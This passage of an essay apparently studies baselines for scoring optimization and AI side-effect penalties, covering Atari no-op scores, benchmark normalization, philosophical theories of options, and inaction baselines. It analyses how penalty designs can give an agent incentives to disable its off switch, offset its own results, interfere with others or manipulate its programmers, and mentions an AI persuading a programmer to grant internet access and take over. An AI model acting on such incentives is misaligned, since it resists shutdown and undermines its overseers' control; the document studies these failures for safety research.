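| Asteroids | 1,526.7 | 140.0 | 907.3 | 4,660.6 |
| Freeway | 0 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 0.4 |

Journey Escape, Tennis and Double Dunk support Altair. Players can lose points in all three, and an agent can avoid this by doing nothing. None of the trained programs did better than that. In Boxing, however, an opponent keeps punching a player who does nothing, so random play is much better. It is also better in Asteroids, where some random shots hit something.

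Across 55 games, the best constant action beats random play in 27, loses in 25 and ties in three. This comparison favours constant play, because the researchers chose the best of 18 actions after seeing the results. Doing nothing would therefore beat random play in at most 27 games. In Freeway, for example, the constant agent outscored every trained program, but by holding a useful action. Random play can be far more destructive than inaction, as Altair feared, but in these games it often isn't.

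The researchers also found that the random agent's score was an awkward unit of measurement. They tried dividing each program's score by the absolute value of the random agent's average. In Freeway, the random agent scores almost nothing, so 10 or 20 points turned into a normalized score in the thousands. As an alternative, they placed each program's score on a range from the worst to the best of 37 simple agents: the random agent, one agent for each action that always took that action, and one agent for each action that took it 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. A program had to beat all 37 to score above 1, which it couldn't achieve just by doing nothing.

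### What recent benchmarks count as zero

Many benchmarks now set random play at 0 and very good play at 1. Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, does this for 37 small grid-based tasks, which test abilities such as navigation, planning and memory. The formula for each task is

score = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (oracle's return − random agent's return)

where the return is the total reward and the oracle is a hand-written program that plays nearly as well as possible in most cases. The best agent in the first comparison, a small language model trained on the oracle's games, averaged 0.447. Other researchers have used a skilled human as the upper reference point instead of an oracle.

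Making every effect a hundred times larger doesn't change this score. In the example with 1,000 outputs, doing nothing scores 0.98 / 10.98 = 0.09 with either set of actuators. If only the losses become a hundred times larger, doing nothing scores 98.99 / 108.99 = 0.91, so an agent can get most of the available score by not causing a disaster.

The Atari results show that this can happen in real games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and UCT search scores 1, an agent that does nothing scores 0.39 in Double Dunk, 0.70 in Journey Escape and 0.90 in Tennis. Someone who saw only the Tennis score might think that an agent that never hits the ball plays nearly as well as UCT search.

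In other environments, the choice of baseline hardly matters. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for simulated robots. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot must run, random movements score −289 and optimal play scores 10,574. An agent that earned no reward would get a normalized score of only 0.03.

Some benchmarks report the score from random play alongside the agents' scores instead of subtracting it. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on interactive behavioural experiments, ran a script that pressed random valid keys for 100 sessions. It then tightened two of its checks, dropped one and replaced another because random key presses had passed them too easily. Even after these changes, the script scored 0.184 on one level of the benchmark, partly because a few statistical tests will always find a pattern in noise.

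The conventional zero for Procgen games is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. This agent can learn that some actions are usually better than others, but it can't respond to what is happening. According to *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, random play usually scores below zero on this scale. In Dodgeball, a trained agent scored −0.02 on unfamiliar levels and random play scored −0.06. The trained agent had therefore learned something compared with random play, but it did slightly worse than the blind agent.

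Other benchmarks set the zero point without a reference agent. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) divides an agent's raw score by a reference score for each game, so the game's designers determine what zero means. In a game that starts everyone with 100 points, an agent would get credit before it did anything.

When a system already works, the more natural question is whether the agent has improved it. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents adjust the settings used to train machine-learning models. An agent scores 0 for matching the result from the original settings, 1 for reaching a stronger reference result, and below 0 for making things worse. Random settings would be an odd choice for the zero point here, since an agent could make a well-tuned model much worse and still do better than random.

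Electricity grids are an even clearer case, because people have already optimized them and mistakes are expensive. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2021) describes a simulator in which an agent can switch power lines on and off or change how they connect at substations. Switching off a line only reduces the grid's capacity, which makes the remaining lines more likely to overload. A real line that melts can take weeks and millions of euros to replace. The simulator includes a do-nothing policy and two random ones, one that disconnects lines and one that rearranges substations.

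The organizers of a competition based on this problem scored inaction as zero. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes a revised score that runs from the do-nothing agent's performance to an oracle's. In *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), the do-nothing agent again gets 0 by definition, while the best agents average about 49. Inaction is still a demanding enough baseline to be useful, but it isn't safe, because demand changes and equipment fails while the agent does nothing. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a trained agent kept a small simulated grid running for 87% of the time steps on average, significantly longer than an agent that did nothing.

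### Measuring the damage

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, rejected random action as a reference point for measuring how much harm an AI might do, because its effects vary so much between environments. Their example was Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. If people have built a city there, an AI player that acts at random will almost certainly leave it standing, so the result will be only slightly worse than without the AI. In another environment, random actions could be disastrous. This was an informal argument rather than an experiment, but the Atari scores vary in much the same way.

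They used two other reference points instead. The first, V₀, is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The second, V₁, is the expected value of a course of events that is independent of people's preferences and comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. In Minecraft, this might mean filling every cell of the world with a random block, or leaving them all empty. Either would destroy the city, but an AI that deliberately built whatever people hated most would do worse.

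An agent's performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀

This makes sense only if V₀ is greater than V₁. In one of their examples, people gradually move towards a desirable square on a grid. V₀ is about 7.8 and V₁ is 0. An agent that reduces the expected value to 3.9 has undone half of the benefit, so it has performed catastrophically to degree 0.5.

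We can measure how destructive random outputs are in a particular environment by scoring a random agent on the same scale. In Minecraft, its score would be close to 0. If the agent were driving a bulldozer through a real city, its score would be higher, though probably still far below 1, because one bulldozer driven at random would leave most of the city intact.

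## Whether options are outputs or states of the world

Before offering the bulldozer reply, the commenter had misread Altair's objection that random outputs are destructive and answered that misreading. The commenter took him to mean that a powerful enough AI chooses among arrangements of matter. If every arrangement were an option, a random choice would shuffle all the atoms in the universe and destroy almost everything people value, which nobody would accept as a status quo.

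The commenter called this way of describing options a type error, a programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a word. In the commenter's example, someone can decide to drive to New York, but deciding to "be in New York" is a type error. Similarly, an AI may be clever enough to rearrange all the matter in the universe, but its decisions are values returned by a subroutine running inside it, not arrangements of matter. If the AI has a robot body, random values make the body flail. If it writes to a text terminal, they produce gibberish, most of which leaves the world almost unchanged. A few of the possible strings, however, would persuade the programmer to give the AI internet access, after which it could take over the world.

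Those strings would be extremely rare. Suppose the terminal accepts messages of 100 characters, each a letter or a space. There are 27¹⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 10¹⁴³. Even if a billion billion of them would persuade the programmer, the chance that a random message is one of them is about one in 10¹²⁵.

### Whether this answers Altair

Altair replied with the example of the car, and the commenter admitted misreading him and withdrew the argument. Random signals to a car's controls are already outputs, so treating options as outputs doesn't answer Altair's objection.

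The point might still be right, and it applies more naturally to Yudkowsky's measure than to anything Altair had written, because *Measuring Optimization Power* counts states of the world whether or not the agent could have produced them.

Counting states causes problems when an agent can't be sure what it will achieve. In Armstrong's example with eight states, suppose the agent's plan gives it an even chance of state 7, which scores 3 bits, and state 4, which scores 1. The average is 2 bits, the same as for state 6. If the utility of state 7 rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than state 6, but both still score 2 bits. Armstrong also considered treating every probabilistic mixture of the states as a further outcome. There are infinitely many mixtures, and none is as good as being certain of state 7, so state 7 makes up a zero share of the outcomes and its score becomes infinite.

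A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested counting outputs instead of states of the world. An agent can't send half of one signal and half of another. Each signal leads to its own distribution of possible outcomes, so it has a single expected utility. A gamble belongs in the reference set only if some signal would produce it. Counting outputs also avoids matching worlds that contain the agent with worlds that don't.

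These are good reasons to prefer outputs, but they don't show that Yudkowsky made a type error. When we say that an archer hit a small target on a large wall, we are describing how small the target was, not claiming that the archer chose among all the points on the wall. Likewise, an observer can compare an outcome with all possible states of the world without claiming that those states were the agent's options. The commenter's argument is about what an agent chooses among, and a further argument is needed to show that an observer must use the same set.

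### What philosophers count as an option

The commenter's example, "drive to New York", is not an output either, because it requires a car that starts and roads that are open. At most, the driver's brain sends signals to some muscles. It is hard to say exactly what someone's options are, and *Options as mentalia* (2026) says that philosophers have rarely tried, because they usually start from a well-defined set.

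*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) compares two classic models of options. Leonard Savage treated an option as a function that gives an outcome for each state the world might be in. Eating a berry from an unfamiliar bush, for example, leads to a pleasant snack if it is a blueberry and to poisoning if it is a tutsan berry. Richard Jeffrey treated an option as a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I eat a berry from this bush". On Jeffrey's model, "I am in New York" is the right type of thing to be an option, but it is a poor candidate because the agent can't be sure of making it true.

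In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) gives an example in which this uncertainty matters. Jane is hiking and comes to a raging creek. She can in fact wade across, but she seriously doubts that she can. If wading across is one of her options, we calculate its expected utility by assuming that she gets across, which gives a failed attempt a probability of zero.

Suppose Jane thinks she has a 70% chance of getting across. Crossing is worth 10, a failed attempt is worth −50, looking for an easier crossing upstream is worth 6, and going home is worth 0. If crossing is an option, it is worth 10 and looks best. If her option is instead *deciding* to cross, it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 and is the worst. How her options are defined also affects a baseline that averages over them. The average is 5.33 in the first case and −0.67 in the second, so going upstream scores 0.67 above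 the baseline in the first case and 6.67 above it in the second.

Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make. He wants a theory on which an agent can take each of her options, believes she can, and has the same options as anyone else with the same beliefs and desires. To support the last requirement, he compares Jane, who can cross a creek, with a twin who has the same beliefs and desires but cannot cross it. If crossing were an option only for Jane, it might be that she ought to cross and her twin ought to go home, though neither could know which applied to her.

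Hedden rejects the view that an agent's options are whatever she is able to do, which he attributes to Jeffrey and David Lewis. Schwarz argues in a blog post that this attribution is wrong. Jeffrey, at least, requires in one of the passages Hedden quotes that the agent be sure the option will come true if she wishes it to. Jane isn't sure, so crossing would not count as an option for her under that requirement.

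In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) argues that Hedden's requirements would leave everyone without any options. Anyone could have a mental duplicate who is about to be hit by an unseen bus. The duplicate has no time to make a decision, and so has no options. If people with the same mental states must have the same options, the original person has none either. Koon keeps the requirement that people are able to take their options, and accepts that what they are able to do depends partly on the world around them.

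This can make a baseline depend on things the agent knows nothing about. In one of Koon's examples, a man with savings can invest them or buy lottery tickets. He could also jump into a woodchipper, except that a guardian angel would change his mind before he decided to. Koon thinks jumping is therefore not one of the man's options, but that the man can still be criticized for buying lottery tickets when he could have invested.

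Suppose investing is worth 100, the tickets are worth −5 and jumping is worth −10,000. If jumping counts as an option, the average is about −3,302, and buying the tickets scores about 3,297. If it doesn't, the average is 47.5, and buying the tickets scores −52.5. The angel's presence determines whether buying the tickets counts as a great success or a failure, even though she never has to intervene.

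Koon proposes that each of a person's options specifies what every muscle and mental faculty under their conscious control will do over a short period. This is similar to the commenter's idea of using every combination of nerve impulses, but coarser. If nobody can choose to move a hand six micrometres rather than seven, those movements don't count as separate options.

Schwarz's own proposal is even closer to the commenter's. Schwarz gives each command that a robot can send to its motors an arbitrary tag, which carries no information about the command's effects. The robot chooses among the tags and learns from experience what tends to follow each one. "Move left" is not a suitable option, because a command that normally moves the robot left may fail if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. "Move left with probability 0.8" isn't suitable as a permanent description either, because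 that probability should fall if the robot learns that the floor is wet.

He would model human decisions in the same way, partly because of Jeffrey's example of an expert marksman. The marksman controls his aim so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of configurations of his joints, none of which he could describe. This is a problem for Hedden's theory, because "I decide to shoot at the target" describes thousands of different choices.

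Hedden, Koon and Schwarz disagree about what an agent's options are, but none of them would count an arrangement of all the matter in the universe as one, so the commenter was right about that point at least.

### Searches and controllers

For some optimizers, it hardly matters whether options are outputs or outcomes. In *Selection vs Control*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimization that Yudkowsky's measure treats alike. In *selection*, a process tries possibilities, gets feedback on how good each one is, and settles on one. For example, a program that searches for a short delivery route can output any route in its search space, and the route is also what we want to judge. We can therefore compare its answer with a route picked at random, without imagining a different history of the world.

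In *control*, a process gets only one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to steer but can fly only one path. The other paths are counterfactual, so someone has to decide which ones to include and what an unoptimized path would look like.

A controller's score can differ greatly depending on whether the options are outputs or outcomes. Suppose a missile comes within 10 metres of a target in a cube of airspace 10 kilometres across. Points that close to the target fill about one part in 240 million of the cube, so the missile scores about 28 bits if the reference set is every place it could have ended up, with equal weight on equal volumes. But the launcher had already pointed it in roughly the right direction. If one in a thousand random sequences of steering signals would have brought it as close, it scores only 10 bits against random outputs.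 The second score seems better for judging the guidance system because it excludes the effect of the launcher's aim.

Many powerful controllers also contain a search. A chess program plays a real game one move at a time, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski points out that we can judge such a system by how well it chooses within its own model or by how well it does in reality. A route planner with an old map might find the best of a million routes on the map and still send a driver towards a bridge that closed last year. Its route would compare very well with a random one on the map, but perhaps badly on the actual roads.

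Demski isn't sure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same system. If they are two ways of analysing it, an observer may be able to choose between these baselines even after settling what the system is.

### The same outputs, listed differently

Even if we agree that options are outputs, we still have to list them. How we list them matters much less in ordinary decision theory, where the aim is to find the best option, because listing an option twice changes the average over options but not which one is best.

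Suppose a robot reads one byte from its control program. A byte can take 256 values, but only six are valid commands, and the robot ignores the rest. One of the valid commands drives it into a wall, which costs 60. The other five are harmless and worth 0. The average over all bytes is −60/256 = −0.23, while the average over valid commands is −60/6 = −10. The table shows how a program that sends a harmless command would score:

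| Reference set | Average | Raw score | Divided by the standard deviation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 bytes | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Six valid commands | −10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

Mennen's correction reduces the gap between the two scores from a factor of about 43 to about 7.

There are other reasonable lists. We could treat all 250 invalid bytes as a single option, doing nothing, which makes seven options and an average of −8.57. Or an engineer might make 50 of the invalid bytes into alternative codes for the command that causes the crash. The average over all bytes would be −11.95, even though the robot would have no new abilities.

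The commenter's claim that most gibberish is harmless therefore depends on the format of the outputs. Random text changes little because most strings of characters mean nothing. If a designer saved space by giving every possible code a meaning, random output could be much more destructive. Similarly, random characters typed at a command line almost always produce an error message, but random valid commands could soon delete something important.

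The philosophical theories rule out some lists of options, but not enough of them. Schwarz requires a separate option for every decision the agent could make. He also excludes any option that another option entails, so someone who can raise their left hand or their right hand doesn't have "raise a hand" as a third option. Neither rule settles whether the robot's program is choosing a command or a byte. Schwarz acknowledges a similar difficulty with people, whose movements seem to pass through a hierarchy of control systems, and he ignores the hierarchy to simplify his model.

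Koon considers but rejects merging options that have the same expected utility. Someone might save five dogs by volunteering at a pound or by working overtime and donating the money, and these are clearly different things to do. By the same reasoning, the 250 invalid bytes would probably count as separate options if the program could choose each of them, even though the robot ignores them all.

Armstrong's printer example, which he credits to a commenter called Tim Tyler, shows that replacing states with outputs doesn't prevent this kind of inflation. The printed numbers are the agent's outputs, yet printing 0 scores twice as many bits with a twenty-digit printer as with a ten-digit one. If each number's utility is its negative, the raw score grows even faster, from about 5 billion to about 50 billion billion.

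Mennen's correction solves this version of the problem. The average distance from 0 and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, so printing 0 scores about 1.73 with either printer. The correction doesn't help with the robot, because adding codes that do nothing changes the proportions of good and bad outputs instead of spreading them out.

It also fails on another example from the discussion of Armstrong's post. Suppose someone asks a program for the smallest prime between a million and a billion, then asks again with an upper limit of a trillion. The answer is the same, and the problem is essentially no harder. But if the program could output any whole number in the range, the correct answer scores about 30 bits the first time and 40 the second. If the correct answer is worth 1 and every other number is worth 0, its normalized score rises from about 32,000 to about a million.

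### The case for equal weights

These examples make Altair's objection that equal weights need a justification harder to dismiss. The commenter saw no reason to weight options differently "unless you know what 'half an option' means", but the robot's codes give that phrase a straightforward meaning. If one command has a single code and another has two, then weighting every code equally gives the first command half the weight of the second. Someone who insists on equal weights still has to say what should be weighted equally, such as codes or commands.

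Equal weights can also be ambiguous when an agent acts more than once. Suppose it can either stop, which ends the episode, or continue and choose one of nine further actions. There are ten complete sequences of actions, so weighting the sequences equally gives stopping a weight of 1/10. Weighting the options equally at each step gives it a weight of 1/2. This ambiguity can easily arise with controllers, because their earlier choices often affect which later ones are available. It doesn't arise with the commenter's network link, which can carry the same number of bits every second whatever the AI has already sent.

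If an agent can write messages of any length, the messages can't all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and any positive weight would add up to more than 1. The commenter who proposed random DNA as a baseline for evolution avoided this problem by setting a maximum length, but then the score may depend on that maximum, as it does for the printer.

The post *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* criticizes a similar shortcut, which turns a ranking of states into numbers by giving the worst state 0, the next worst 1, and so on. It compares this to using equal probabilities to represent Knightian uncertainty, where we have no basis for assigning any probabilities, and regards both as unjustified. The same criticism applies to equal weights on outputs if we use them only because we don't know what other weights to use.

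A better justification is that equal weights describe an agent that lacks particular knowledge. In the robot example, −0.23 is the average result of replacing the control program with a source of random bits. The other average, −10, is the expected result for a program that has information about which commands are valid but not about what they do. If the program had to discover the valid commands itself, it deserves credit for that, so the average over all bytes is the fairer baseline. If its designer supplied a list of them, the average over the valid commands is fairer. Both averages use equal weights, but the observer has to decide how much knowledge to take for granted.

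### Forest fires and other optimizers without outputs

Altair also objected that many optimizers, such as natural selection, car factories and forest fires, don't have a definite set of outputs. We could treat either the finished cars or the signals to the machines as a car factory's output, and get very different scores. It is hard to find anything in a forest fire to treat as an output.

The commenter asked how anyone could define an optimization process without defining its output. They couldn't make a forest fire fit the proposal, but took this as a good sign, because the concept would probably be too broad if we could usefully describe everything as an optimizer.

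Altair disagreed. He thought forest fires were definitely optimizers because they consistently lead to a small subset of possible futures, those in which the forest has burned down. He suggested that they minimize chemical energy, and that we could measure how well they do it by counting the carbon-based molecules they turn into carbon dioxide. But people can think of measures like that only because they already understand fires. Altair wanted an algorithm that could find the right measure without human help.

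A fire reliably pushes a forest towards one kind of result, but that may be too weak a condition. *Selection vs Control* discusses a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle even though it has no meaningful sensors or actuators. Demski suggests that a good measure of control might give a bottle cap a very low score and a thermostat a high one, because a thermostat detects changes in temperature and corrects them. A forest fire spreads to whatever will burn, and doesn't obviously correct for anything. On this view, a measure of skill could reasonably exclude fires, although Altair's broader concept would include them.

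The commenter then suggested including them by comparing the rate of oxidation under a flame with the average rate across all surfaces in some reference class, including any that are on fire. We would choose the class ourselves, because choosing a set of options is part of defining the optimizer, and we should define the optimizer in whatever way best helps us understand the world.

This compares the fire with other things that exist instead of with random outputs, and the result depends heavily on which things we include. Suppose a burning plot of forest oxidizes 1,000 kilograms of wood an hour, and an unburned plot oxidizes almost none. In a class of 100 plots of which one is on fire, the average is 10 kilograms, so the fire scores 990. In a class of plots that are all burning equally fast, it scores zero. With the commenter's answer we can measure almost anything, but someone has to choose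 the comparison, which Altair hoped an algorithm could make unnecessary.

If the reference class is part of the definition, two observers can give the same agent different scores without disagreeing about anything that happened. This causes little trouble when they compare two programs that control the same robot. If one program gets a raw score of 5 and the other gets 3, the first stays 2 points ahead whatever average we subtract from both. Dividing both results by the same standard deviation changes the size of the gap but not which program is ahead. But if the programs control robots with different command formats, one may score higher only because its robot has more ways to crash, which lowers the average subtracted from its raw score.

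## Doing nothing as the zero point in side-effect penalties

Designers subtract a side-effect penalty from the reward an agent learns to maximize, so a badly chosen baseline leads the agent to learn the wrong behavior.

The main argument for using inaction as the baseline is that it filters out changes the agent didn't cause. Suppose a robot vacuums a flat while a child eats the last slice of cake and the milk goes off. The flat has changed in three ways since the morning, but two of them would have happened even if the robot had stayed in its dock. Comparing the flat with what inaction would have produced leaves only the clean carpet as the robot's effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the baseline as what happens by default, which needn't be safe or useful, so a bad result like the sour milk can be part of the baseline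 and not count as a side effect.

Two years earlier, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had written the penalized reward in a general form:

penalized reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how much the deviation matters. Armstrong and Levinstein use the same form for an AI's whole utility, U = u − μR. They also want u to have an upper limit that the AI can get close to fairly easily, so that no enormous gain in u is available to offset an enormous impact R.

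A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Suppose any irreversible change carries a 5-point penalty. A robot that could gain 1 point by walking through a vase to save a second will go around it, but a robot that earns 50 points for making an omelette will still break the eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but it would rule out the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it.

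### Where the null action comes from

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. As in Armstrong's earlier example of the disciple AI, a rare random event can block a signal on a wire, and here the AI stays off if that happens. They call the signal's arrival X and its failure ¬X, and they again group worlds by the values of a huge number of variables. One of their candidate penalties is

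R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a combination of values for all the variables, and the maximum is over all such combinations. With billions of variables, nearly every combination has a minute probability. R therefore stays close to zero unless the AI makes some particular combination likely, and an AI that caused a great but unpredictable upheaval might receive hardly any penalty.

The comparison also depends on what people would do if the signal failed. They would probably try again, so the world without the AI would soon have it too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that designers could make the AI disregard later attempts. They also suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody outside could see whether it was running. Any difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions rather than from people's reactions to its existence.

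Researchers who test penalties in simple computer games avoid most of the difficulty of defining inaction by including a "no-op" among the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. This doesn't settle what inaction means elsewhere, since some environments have no such action, and a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues take the baseline policy as given and leave how to choose it to later work.

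A more abstract approach is to pick one policy, define its result as what happens when "the AI does nothing", and penalize every other policy by how far its expected results are from that baseline. Armstrong noticed a problem when there is more than one AI. Suppose two AIs share a task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each can reason that its own inaction would make almost no difference, because the other would do the work. Both therefore receive almost no penalty, even if together they transform the world.

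### Four baselines in symbols

Even after designers agree on a no-op, they have to decide when the imagined inaction begins. Let s(t, k) be the state at time t if the agent takes its first k actions and then does nothing. The actual state at time t is s(t, t).

| Baseline | States compared | Best-known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s(t, t) with s(0, 0) | Interference with other agents and natural change |
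| Inaction from the start | s(t, t) with s(t, 0) | Offsetting, or undoing the agent's own useful results |
| Inaction for one step | s(t, t) with s(t, t − 1) | Blindness to delayed effects |
| Inaction for one step, then simulated further inaction | s(t + j, t) with s(t + j, t − 1), for later times j | No reason to prevent a delayed effect once it is under way |

After five actions, for example, the one-step baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken its first four actions and skipped the fifth. The last baseline in the table starts from the same two states and simulates what would happen in each if the agent did nothing from then on. Researchers call each simulation an inaction rollout.

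### Interference

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute, but it penalizes the agent for everything that has changed since the agent began, including the position of a clock's hands. The agent therefore has a reason to stop other things from changing.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem with a game set in a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, who will eat it if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a particular square, and it can take the dish off the belt on the way without losing any time. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so once the customer has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is intact. An agent that has to preserve its access to those states will therefore take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

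With either kind of inaction as the baseline, the customer also eats the sushi in the imaginary world, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave a formal test for interference. They set the task reward to zero everywhere, so the agent receives only the reward or penalty meant to prevent side effects. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. The test seems reasonable because an agent with no task has no good reason to depart from the default.

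### Offsetting

In a variant of the sushi example, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase breaks in the imagined world where the agent does nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can earn the reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

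Suppose the agent earns 50 points for the rescue and loses 2 points for the deviation at each of the remaining 18 steps. If it leaves the vase safe, it ends up with 50 − 36 = 14 points. If it puts the vase back quickly and is penalized for only two steps, it ends up with 46.

The same incentive could be disastrous in a more capable system. An AI that cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the annual number of deaths where it would have been. It might also manipulate its programmers into doing whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle.

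The one-step baseline removes this incentive. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced it in *Conservative Agency* so that the agent is penalized for an action only once, when it acts. After the vase is off the belt, doing nothing for a step leaves it there, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving it alone.

### Delayed effects

The one-step baseline has trouble with actions whose effects are delayed. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the only difference at the next step is that the vase is in the air instead of in the agent's hand. By the time the vase hits the ground, skipping the latest action wouldn't save it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

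Turner and colleagues worked through a similar case with an off switch. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two time steps. Suppose the penalty measures the change in how much reward the agent could collect by staying on, where it earns 1 point per step and each point is worth γ times the one before. If the agent disables the switch immediately, it can collect 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next and collect γ/(1 − γ), so the difference is only 1. Compared with being shut down, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996. The one-step comparison therefore penalizes the agent for acting now instead of one step later, and hardly at all for avoiding shutdown.

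Inaction rollouts fix the problem in both examples. The vase breaks if we simulate the agent doing nothing after letting go of it, but stays intact if we simulate the agent doing nothing while still holding it. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues averaged over all later times, giving less weight to more distant ones.

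### The door example

Rollouts still leave a gap, which Krakovna and colleagues identified with an example. An agent must open the front door of a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, a rollout correctly predicts that the vase will break, and the agent is penalized. It gets this penalty whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so walking away adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to save the vase.

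Suppose that reaching the store is worth 10, closing the door costs 1 in lost time, and a designer charges 3 for a broken vase and nothing for any other change. The agent's total depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 7 | 9 |
| Inaction from the start | 7 | 9 |
| Inaction for one step | 10 | 9 |
| Inaction for one step, then simulated inaction | 7 | 6 |

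If the designer also penalized the agent for preventing a change that would have happened by default, the last total would fall from 6 to 3, because an intact vase would count as a deviation.

Closing the door is also offsetting, since it undoes the effects of opening the door. Krakovna argued in 2020 that this creates a tradeoff. We want the agent to undo effects that aren't part of its task, such as a draught in the hall, but not effects the task is meant to produce, such as the rescue of the vase on the belt. The one-step baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while inaction from the start can encourage both.

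Krakovna and her colleagues recommended an inaction baseline that runs from the start, combined with a task reward that encourages the agent to preserve the result. A designer could give the agent 5 points for every step at which the vase is safe, instead of 50 points once for taking it off the belt. With a penalty of 2 points a step, the agent would then gain 3 points a step by leaving the rescued vase alone. Krakovna also suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, which would suit tasks that give rewards only occasionally. After the agent rescued the vase, the baseline would restart from a state with the vase off the belt.

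Krakovna argues that a reward function already has to specify what the agent should achieve, even if it can't list everything the agent should avoid. This is convincing for the vase, but less so for a task with many welcome consequences. Rewarding an AI for every cured cancer patient would give it a reason not to reverse the cures, but no reason to leave the resulting population growth alone. The designer would have to anticipate that consequence and reward it too.

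Inaction from the start is also harder to calculate over long periods. If an agent has been working for a year, this baseline requires simulating the whole year as if the agent had done nothing. The one-step baseline requires only the previous state and a prediction of what would follow from inaction.

Random events make this even harder. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone when this is going to happen, and to avoid breaking the vase when it isn't. The agent therefore needs to know what would have happened on this particular occasion, rather than an average over all the possibilities. In a simulator, researchers can rerun the same random events without the agent, but it is unclear how anyone could do so in the real world.

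### Measuring the deviation

Once a baseline state is chosen, a side-effect penalty still needs a way to measure distance from it. A simple measure is how hard it would be to reach the baseline state from the current one. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already in y and falls by a factor γ for each step needed to get there. The deviation of the current state s from the baseline state s′ is then 1 − R(s; s′). But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase, the agent gets no further penalty for breaking more.

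Relative reachability asks instead how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all N states y. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either intact or broken, which makes 1,024 combinations. Ignore how long it takes to reach each one, and assume that nobody can mend a vase. All 1,024 are reachable at the start. After one vase breaks, only 512 are, so the deviation is 0.5. After all ten break, only one is, and the deviation is 0.999. This is better than giving both cases a score of 1, though the first vase still costs as much as the other nine together.

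Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could go on to collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Suppose three auxiliary goals would be worth 5, 8 and 2 after the no-op, and 3, 8 and 1 after the agent breaks a machine. The penalty for breaking it is the total difference, 3. Turner and colleagues divide this by the total after the no-op, 15, so that the result doesn't depend on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. The idea is that an action that affects the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also affect its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

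The attainable utility measure penalizes increases in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as decreases. Disabling the off switch makes the agent more able to pursue nearly every goal, so a measure that penalized only decreases would let the agent disable it without penalty. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing increases can also discourage changes that people want.

### Early tests in small grids

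Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in small grid games. They trained an agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The sushi and vase games tested interference and offsetting. In a third game, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. These are the results for relative reachability, with more distant states counting for less:

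| Game | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction for one step, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase on the belt | Leaves it safe | Puts it back | Leaves it safe |
| Box | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner |

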